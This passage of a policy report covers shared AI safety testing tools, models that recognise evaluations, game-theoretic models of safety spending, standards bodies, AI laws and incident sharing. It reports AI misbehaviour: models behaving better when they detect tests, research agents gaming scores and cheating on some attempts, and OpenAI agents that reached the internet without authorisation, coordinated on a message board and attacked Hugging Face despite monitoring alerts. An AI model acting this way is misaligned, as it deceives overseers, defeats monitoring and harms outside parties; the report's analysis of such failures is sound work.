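Tests depend on outside software, and an update to it can break them. Arcadia Impact reported that a new version of a Hugging Face package had stopped some tests in the library from working. Other faults give no warning, such as a wrongly configured tool that lowers a model's score. Staff at AISI and CAISI therefore checked the tests themselves before relying on them, which duplicated work that the library was supposed to save.

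In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for three full-time posts to maintain the library, up from 1.5. AISI's contract, worth £53,000 for three months, covered 1.2 posts. Arcadia Impact estimated that it would have less than two-thirds of the programming time it needed just to answer bug reports and review contributions promptly. It raised the $50,000 it sought from private donors, but two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over. A programmer who writes extensions for Inspect also sought donations, asking for $10,000 on the donation site Manifund to cover the next month's work.

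Tests can also lose their value while the software still works. Once every model passes a test, it can't show which model is safer. Capable models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they would in real use. In January 2026, Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more lifelike by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47 per cent in how often the target remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without remarking on it. A later version, released in May, can test the target inside the real software it would be used with.

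These repairs have not solved the problem. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it so often recognised the tests, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. Six days after the model's launch, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Publishing a test may also make it useful for less time, because developers can train their models on similar material. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried this, building training data in the format of the tests that would be used to score them.

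| Shared item | What an adopter needs | What wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A secure place to run code, computing power, access to models | Compatibility with other software |
| Inspect Evals | Inspect, and staff to check each test | Tests that break or become too easy |
| Petri | Strong models to act as auditor and judge | Scenarios that models recognise |
| Direct preference optimisation | Weights, pairs of answers, computing power | The pairs, though the method itself lasts |

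Two developers can both use an up-to-date copy of Petri and still get different results. *Audit tools of the trade* found that Petri's findings can depend on the background material the auditor receives. Each developer can use the tool to look for faults in its own model, but to compare results, companies must also agree on the settings.

### Who pays, and why firms publish at all

Shared tools are public goods, so companies build too few of them. Maintenance is neglected more than invention, because a researcher can build a career on publishing a new test but gets little credit for keeping it running two years later. Arcadia Impact says the people who wrote the tests it takes in similarly had little reason to spend time on quality checks.

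Governments and charities fill part of the gap. AISI says its Alignment Project had raised £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 research grants. Leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI committed about a hundred times as much to Daybreak, $1 billion, much of it in its own product.

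A company can still benefit from publishing, because writing the standard test lets it influence which faults everyone looks for. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) makes this point about AISI, which helped put risks such as self-improving models on the agenda by including them in its tests. Such influence also makes rivals suspicious. When Anthropic used Petri to compare models in January 2026, its own Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out best, and xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Four months later, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops other tools for Inspect, so that the industry would accept the results as neutral.

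Recruitment probably matters too, because many researchers want to publish. Petri and A3 both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings outside researchers into the company's safety work. A3 is an agent that repairs safety faults by retraining a model, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026, *A3*) released it as open code. Outsiders who use a tool also improve it for free, and Anthropic has asked them to contribute scenarios for Petri.

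A developer that fears a rival's accident has another reason to publish its safety tests, since it benefits whenever a careless company finds a fault in time. Publishing a test gives up little competitive advantage, because rivals learn less about building a strong model from a test than from a training method. But the careless company has to choose to use the test and act on the results.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

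The safety tax varies from one precaution to another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an agent that works more slowly because it explains its reasoning in a form people can read. It recommends improving the safe design to reduce the performance loss, and measuring that loss on realistic tasks. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), making an assistant less harmful can make it less helpful, and researchers still know little about such trade-offs.

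In the cooperation game, a free tool lowered the trust threshold by reducing the disadvantage of being careful alone. Developers in that game could only be careful or careless, but real developers also decide how capable a model to build, and a safer method may lead them to build a more capable one. Suppose each unit of capability adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's risk of causing a disaster, so a model with 10 units has a risk of 2 per cent. Someone publishes a tool that halves the risk per unit, cutting this model's risk to 1 per cent. If the developer then builds a model with 15 units, the risk is 1.5 per cent. With 20 units it is back to 2 per cent, and with 25 it is 2.5 per cent, higher than before the tool existed. This is the compensation effect, the tendency to use part of a safety gain for more speed or capability.

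Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine a related question with a model of a race, which Gan builds on. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, p, and safety, s, depend on the amounts as follows:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as it uses more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax. s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 99, its risk of causing one is 1 per cent.

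A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer bears a cost, d, if there is one. The developers choose their spending at the same time, knowing one another's circumstances. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in an alternative version only the winner can.

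Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of both safety and performance, and between identical developers the effect on risk depends on which grows faster. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the initial risk is 1 per cent, quadrupling all spending doubles the odds of safety when θ is 0, which cuts the risk to about 0.5 per cent. When θ is 1, the risk doesn't change. When θ is 2, the odds halve and the risk rises to almost 2 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when developers can choose their own mix of spending. Cheaper computing power then reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller.

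Unlike cheap computing power, a free safety tool makes only safety cheaper. In these equations, it raises A. Suppose a tool doubles A for two identical developers, with θ at 1, a starting risk of 1 per cent each, and a disaster in which each would lose as much as the prize is worth. If they kept their safety spending the same, each one's risk would fall to 0.5 per cent. But a safer developer gains less from further safety, so each does best to cut its safety spending by a little over a third, which leaves its risk at about 0.64 per cent. These cuts undo roughly a quarter of the gain, but the tool still makes everyone safer.

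That result is more optimistic than the example with 25 units of capability, mainly because the model fixes the value of the prize. If a more capable system also earned more, developers would have a stronger reason to turn safety gains into capability. The model also leaves out companies that might join the race once safety became cheaper, each of which would add its own risk. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

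### Whom to subsidise

In the same model, a funder can make disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving one developer enough cheap computing power, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy to the same developer can reduce safety. The result for large subsidies assumes that the winner does not want to build more advanced AI for its own sake, and acting on it would create something close to a monopoly.

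When one developer is better at turning computing power into performance, the best developer to subsidize depends on the safety tax. If the tax is low, a moderate subsidy does more good when it goes to the weaker developer, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety. If the tax is high, the subsidy does more good when it goes to the stronger developer, whose larger lead relieves some of the pressure to race. In one example with a very high tax, giving no subsidy was best.

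The model supports subsidizing the more cautious developer only in some cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy is the better choice when the cautious developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only a little, the subsidy often makes matters worse. It can also do harm when the cautious developer is cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Its rival, now further behind, cuts back on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for that with its own spending. These results concern computing power, so they don't apply directly to a published test, which every developer can use.

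### Safety research that also makes models stronger

Some safety methods also improve the product. Direct preference optimisation can make a model less likely to seek power, and developers use the same kind of training to make chatbots more useful. Publishing such a method may speed up the race that makes it hard for developers to invest in safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns funders that supporting alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended, could increase large-scale risks.

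The usual reply is to measure a method's effects on both safety and general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks researchers to test whether a method also raises general ability, and to show that it improves safety by more than greater ability would explain. *Safetywashing* (2024) would require companies to meet the same standard before they claim progress on safety. This standard identifies improvements that come only from a larger model. But a careless company is least likely to adopt a method that does nothing for its product, so a method with some commercial value may reduce the total risk more, if it spreads to developers that would otherwise have done nothing.

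### When AI systems do the research

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study by Chen and colleagues that tested whether AI agents can find such methods themselves. It covered ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The models to be repaired were small, with about two to seven billion parameters.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods, then proposed its own and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five safety tests. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the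 result on every test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and Petri detected less misbehaviour in nearly every case. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts.

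The agents' success also depended on good tests already existing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such tests, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research, and they did not check whether the repairs survive heavy further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating. The title of the version on Anthropic's site, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), omits the restriction to well-characterised failures.

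Parts of this work lower the safety tax for everyone. Anthropic published the software that runs the agents, and most of the agents' methods train a model on its own answers, so a developer can apply them without owning a stronger model. The search is also cheap, since running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, excluding the price of the chips. But the search needs a strong model, and developers can rent Claude Opus 4.8 only with Anthropic's permission, which it refuses to Chinese technology firms. An open-weight model might work instead, though the study didn't try one as the researcher.

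Owners of frontier models can run experiments that outside developers cannot, because they have access to unreleased models. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 training examples from the agent, the model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the comparison overstates how well it did, and the early version had already received some safety training. Owners can also use their agents to improve capabilities, where experiments give quicker and clearer results, and Chen and colleagues think that alignment may improve more slowly for that reason.

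## Common standards and the bodies that enforce them

A common standard sets out how a shared test is run, so that outsiders can compare the results, and what a company must do if its model fails. Writing the standard requires cooperation only once. Updating it, checking compliance and punishing violations require an organisation that can keep working even when some of its members want it to stop.

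### What a standard has to fix

A standard needs a definition, a test, a threshold and a consequence. A hypothetical standard for hacking might define a dangerous model as one that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers would turn off the model's safeguards and give it ten attempts to break into a simulated network. The threshold would be one success, and the consequence would be that the developer could release the model only to vetted defenders.

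Small changes to the number of attempts or the spending limit can reverse a test's result. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries but only a 19 per cent chance in two, so a tester who stops after two will usually clear the model. GPT-6 Astra's median successful break-in to AISI's Zero Energy network cost $429, so a limit of $300 a run would have cut off more than half of its successes.

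Developers also have to agree on what they are measuring. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability, with shared limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but it depends on the text and on how the model splits words into tokens, so a standard would have to specify both. Later training and added tools can also make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and perplexity would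 not capture those gains. Perhaps for this reason, Pachocki's limits would also rest on other measurements.

### Why a written standard needs a lasting body

The wording of a standard remains usable even if the companies that wrote it fall out, but its test becomes less useful as models improve. A threshold on Zero Energy would have distinguished between models for about one generation. Someone then has to write a harder test. Developers will find it hard to agree on one among themselves, because each knows roughly how its next model would score and has a reason to argue for a threshold that the model won't reach.

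Traditional standards bodies are slow. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and frontier developers release several models in that time. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found much confusion about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. The 50 experts they interviewed valued the traditional bodies' reputation and broad international membership, but expected problems with the technology's speed and with questions of value. Roberts and Ziosi would leave well-established problems to these bodies and give the newest technical ones to specialist partners.

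A body that can update its standard can also weaken it. To prevent this, *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a federal regulator that could revise the standards as the science improved but never set them below the existing level. Companies then couldn't bargain the rules down when business was bad. However, the regulator might also be stuck with a requirement that turned out to be useless, although the whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

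Auditors need access that a developer can't withdraw after a bad result, and fees that don't depend on pleasing the developer. A sanction has to cost a member more than compliance does. Suppose membership of a standards body is worth $50 million a year to a developer, in reputation and easier sales, and expulsion is the body's harshest sanction. The developer will leave if the standard requires a delay that would cost it $200 million.

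### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

INPO, the institute that American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island, sends a team to each plant about every two years to grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. If these sanctions fail, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close the plant.

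*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how the institute needed that backing at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the board a damning account of the company's management, and the chairman and the president left.

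American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined, which left no outsiders for comparison, and the Commission tightened its own rules during those years. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links a 10 per cent improvement in reactors' operating performance to electricity market reforms and mergers. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed.

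The American chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. For more than a decade the association required no outside inspection and did not punish members that did not follow the codes.

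*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed plants until 2001 and accounted for differences between firms that chose to join and firms that did not. It estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

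In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership cut them by about 69 per cent. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and hurts its workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Companies already had reason to prevent accidents, and shared codes and advice helped them do so. If AI developers behave similarly, a standard without sanctions would improve their security against commercial thieves more than their precautions against disasters that mostly hurt other people.

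Programmes with weak enforcement also tend to attract worse-behaved firms. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms, which could use the label to improve their image. A forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner firms. The chemical association behind Responsible Care began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

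AI developers are in a harder position than the nuclear operators were. Most American electricity companies of the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every reactor. An AI scandal may likewise damage the whole industry, but it may also send the guilty company's customers to its rivals.

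### The AI industry's own bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing and risk thresholds, and gives members a place to discuss safety. It can't punish members that ignore its guidance, so it is more like the early Responsible Care program than INPO.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its funding from the industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). They had hoped for federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed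 to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. They have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to a Chinese summary of that article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent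 auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already runs some, but part of the group doubted that it has the resources to test increasingly complicated models. The group had not settled the rules for membership either. It did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though it might if their models passed a capability threshold that the authority would set. It had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, as a candidate for one of the leading posts, but had not yet approached all the candidates.

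The companies hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and at the beginning of December it was apparently still a plan. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviews events since the developers called for restraint in September. It mentions a voluntary accord at the White House but no new standards body, and finds "no real enforcement".

The three companies modelled the Standards Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that can fine its members and ban them from the business. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join such a body, so a broker that FINRA expels is put out of business. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission must also approve FINRA's main rules.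 The founders of the Standards Authority have not set out what enforcement powers it would have, and no law yet gives it any, so an AI developer could leave and continue selling its models.

Such a body can achieve less if some developers do not join. In the earlier example with three developers, suppose the two careful ones, A and B, form a club and halve their own risks. The chance that nobody causes a disaster rises only from 0.784 to 0.792, because most of the risk comes from C. One objection from companies outside the club is that the rules will favour the firms that write them. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

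### How a law replaces trust

A developer that joins a voluntary standard has to judge whether its rivals will keep to it. A law changes the developer's own payoffs instead. The earlier examples of fines in the cooperation game assumed that the regulator catches every breach. If it catches a fraction q of them and imposes a fine F, the trust threshold reaches zero only when

q·F ≥ d − b.

With d − b equal to 4, as in those examples, a regulator that catches 40 per cent of breaches needs a fine of 10. The developer then has to estimate only its own chance of being caught, not what its rival will do. If the fine is too small or inspections are rare, part of the original problem remains.

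Leaders of the largest developers have asked for such laws. Ya Libnan reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that only a legal mandate could make every company comply, and suggested compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Asking for a mandate makes sense for a company that would accept a delay if its rivals had to as well. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the rules would suit large companies because small ones couldn't afford them.

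### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the leaders of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

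The Accord is weak when measured against the four parts of a standard. It names areas of risk but sets no threshold above which a company must hold a model back. Each company picks its own auditor, and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended without checking whether those controls are sufficient. A company that breaches the Accord faces no legal penalty.

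The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are easy to check because they have yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company has an auditor in January. The Accord also covers Meta and xAI, which are not among the Standards Authority's three founders.

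Even voluntary public promises can have legal consequences. American states can sue companies that deceive the public, which can include advertising precautions they don't take. According to Asianet Newsable, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The suit cites the July attack on Hugging Face. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company can reduce its risk of being sued by promising less.

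### Binding rules and their reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. The framework must cover models the developer uses only internally, which many product rules don't cover. But the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and no outside auditor has to check them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about ten minutes, so the fine alone won't make it delay a major model, though the publicity might. The law leaves much to the officials who apply it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects their choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

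Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits by independent firms from 2028, as the lawyer Tam notes in *United States*. California's law has no such outside check. The 2028 start is a long wait when developers replace their best models every few months, but it gives auditors time to work out how to do the job. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have the state license private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage that its model caused. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that broke the rules would lose its certificate and the defence. This is a stronger sanction than expulsion from a club, but only for a company that fears lawsuits. Certifiers that compete for clients may be tempted to be lenient,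 so the state would have to monitor them and withdraw licences from lax ones.

The European Union has the largest penalties. Under its AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate it, reduce its most serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If skipping a test would earn that developer €500 million, the fine deters it only if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount is at least one in three.

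In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's duties, but those duties still apply to the company. The Act mostly leaves out models that a company uses only for internal work, whereas California's law covers them.

Australia announced a similar system on 10 November 2026, the same day it published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. A new regulator would enforce duties to secure models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how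 large the "significant penalties" would be.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What a breach costs | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | No legal penalty | Withdraw |
| California SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Stop doing business in California |
| California SB 813, as introduced | A private body with a state licence | Loss of a defence in lawsuits | Never apply |
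| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Give up European customers |
| Australia's plan | A new regulator, with independent evaluators | Not yet decided | Give up Australian customers |

Moving its head office does little to help a developer avoid rules that apply wherever its model is sold. A developer in Texas or Singapore that sells its model in France has the same duties as one in Paris. It can avoid them only by leaving the EU market, and few companies would do that to avoid a safety test. Australia has far fewer customers, so a developer might not release a model there if the rules were unusually strict. But if Australia requires roughly the same evidence as the EU, a developer that has already prepared it needs little extra work to comply.

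A federal law would prevent American developers from choosing among the states. Congress has several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act. According to Tam, the bipartisan ones include independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. OpenAI offered its own plan in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and bar the states from making their own. That would give every American developer the same minimum, but the states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved too weak or fell out of date, and so far the states have legislated faster than Congress.

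None of these laws reaches every developer whose carelessness could cause a disaster. A company with no customers, staff or property in Europe can publish a model's weights, and Europeans can download them. The Commission could still fine the company, but would have little to seize if the company refused to pay.

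## Exchanging incident reports and testing each other's models

A law can require a developer to report a serious incident to a government, but rivals whose models may have the same fault also need to know, often within days. Developers can warn one another directly and test one another's models for faults the owner missed. Both require ongoing cooperation, because each warning or test covers only the models and attacks current at the time.

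### What a sender risks

A jailbreak that works today may fail after the next round of training, and by then attackers will have found others. A developer benefits much more from regular warnings than from any single one. The developer that sends a warning takes most of the risk, because it has to admit a failure that customers, regulators and courts may hold against it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

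Suppose that six companies each find one fault every quarter. Telling the others about a fault lowers the finder's payoff by 1 and raises each of its five rivals' payoffs by 0.5. If everyone shares, each company gains 2.5 and loses 1 per quarter, for a net gain of 1.5. A company that keeps quiet gains the full 2.5 for as long as the others keep sending it reports. If they stop from the next quarter on, the formula for repeated games applies, and the company does at least as well by sharing if it gives each quarter at least 0.4 times the weight of the one before.

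But rivals can't tell from silence alone whether a company is hiding faults or has found none. If a company gives each quarter 0.9 times the weight of the previous one, sharing remains its better choice only if rivals discover at least 7 per cent of the faults it hides and then exclude it permanently. If it gives each quarter half the weight of the previous one, they must discover at least two-thirds. A company that expects the race to end soon gives less weight to later quarters, so it is harder to deter from hiding faults.

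### From discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose a researcher at company A finds a prompt that makes A's model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. She repeats the test to make sure, and her team judges the fault serious. Company A changes its own filters, its lawyers approve a warning, and an industry body passes the warning to a named contact at company B. B's staff try the prompt, find that a slightly altered version works on their model, fix the fault and tell A.

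If a researcher at developer A finds a fault but never writes it up, or her team calls it minor, developer B gets no warning. A may also delay the warning until its own filters are ready. That is reasonable, since a leak would help attackers, but A could use the same excuse to wait until after a product launch. A's lawyers may remove the prompt, the model's name and the success rate, so that B knows a fault exists but can't test for it. B's staff may overlook the warning among hundreds of others. B may also fix its model without telling A, which then never learns whether the warning was worth the risk.

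### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for such warnings is a voluntary agreement that all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may exchange:

- flaws, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data;
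- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, or the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better tests, safeguards and plans for handling incidents. This restriction matters most for capabilities of concern, because rivals who receive a warning that a new model is unusually good at hacking also learn how good the model is.

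In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange information on security flaws, collections of jailbreaks, and safety protocols. It also reported that the Forum had used some of this material to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve good or harmful ends. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. But it doesn't say how many warnings members shared or how long it took to fix a flaw after its discovery, and it gives no example of a member fixing a fault because another had reported it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the exchange works. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*,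 points out that the agreement's full text is private, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it.

The best-documented use concerns distillation, in which a developer copies a stronger model's abilities by training a model on its answers. This can cost far less than building an equal model from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been using the Forum to share signs that outsiders, especially in China, are distilling their models without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. Copying is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The story also cites an estimate by American officials that copying costs American developers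 billions of dollars a year in profit.

The exchange of reports on copying shows that the channel works, but it is weak evidence that members would use it to report their own failures, such as an escape by their own agents. A company that reports copying accuses an outsider and protects its own sales, while reporting an escape means admitting fault. Even on copying, members share less than they might because they are unsure what competition law allows.

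The agreement also covers only six companies. Hugging Face, xAI and the Chinese developers are not part of it, though the Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had warnings long before the attack. According to Axios, an internal team noticed around late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

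| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
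| 19 July | A second alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the intrusion and had already informed the police. OpenAI took a week to discover its part and went public a day later. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

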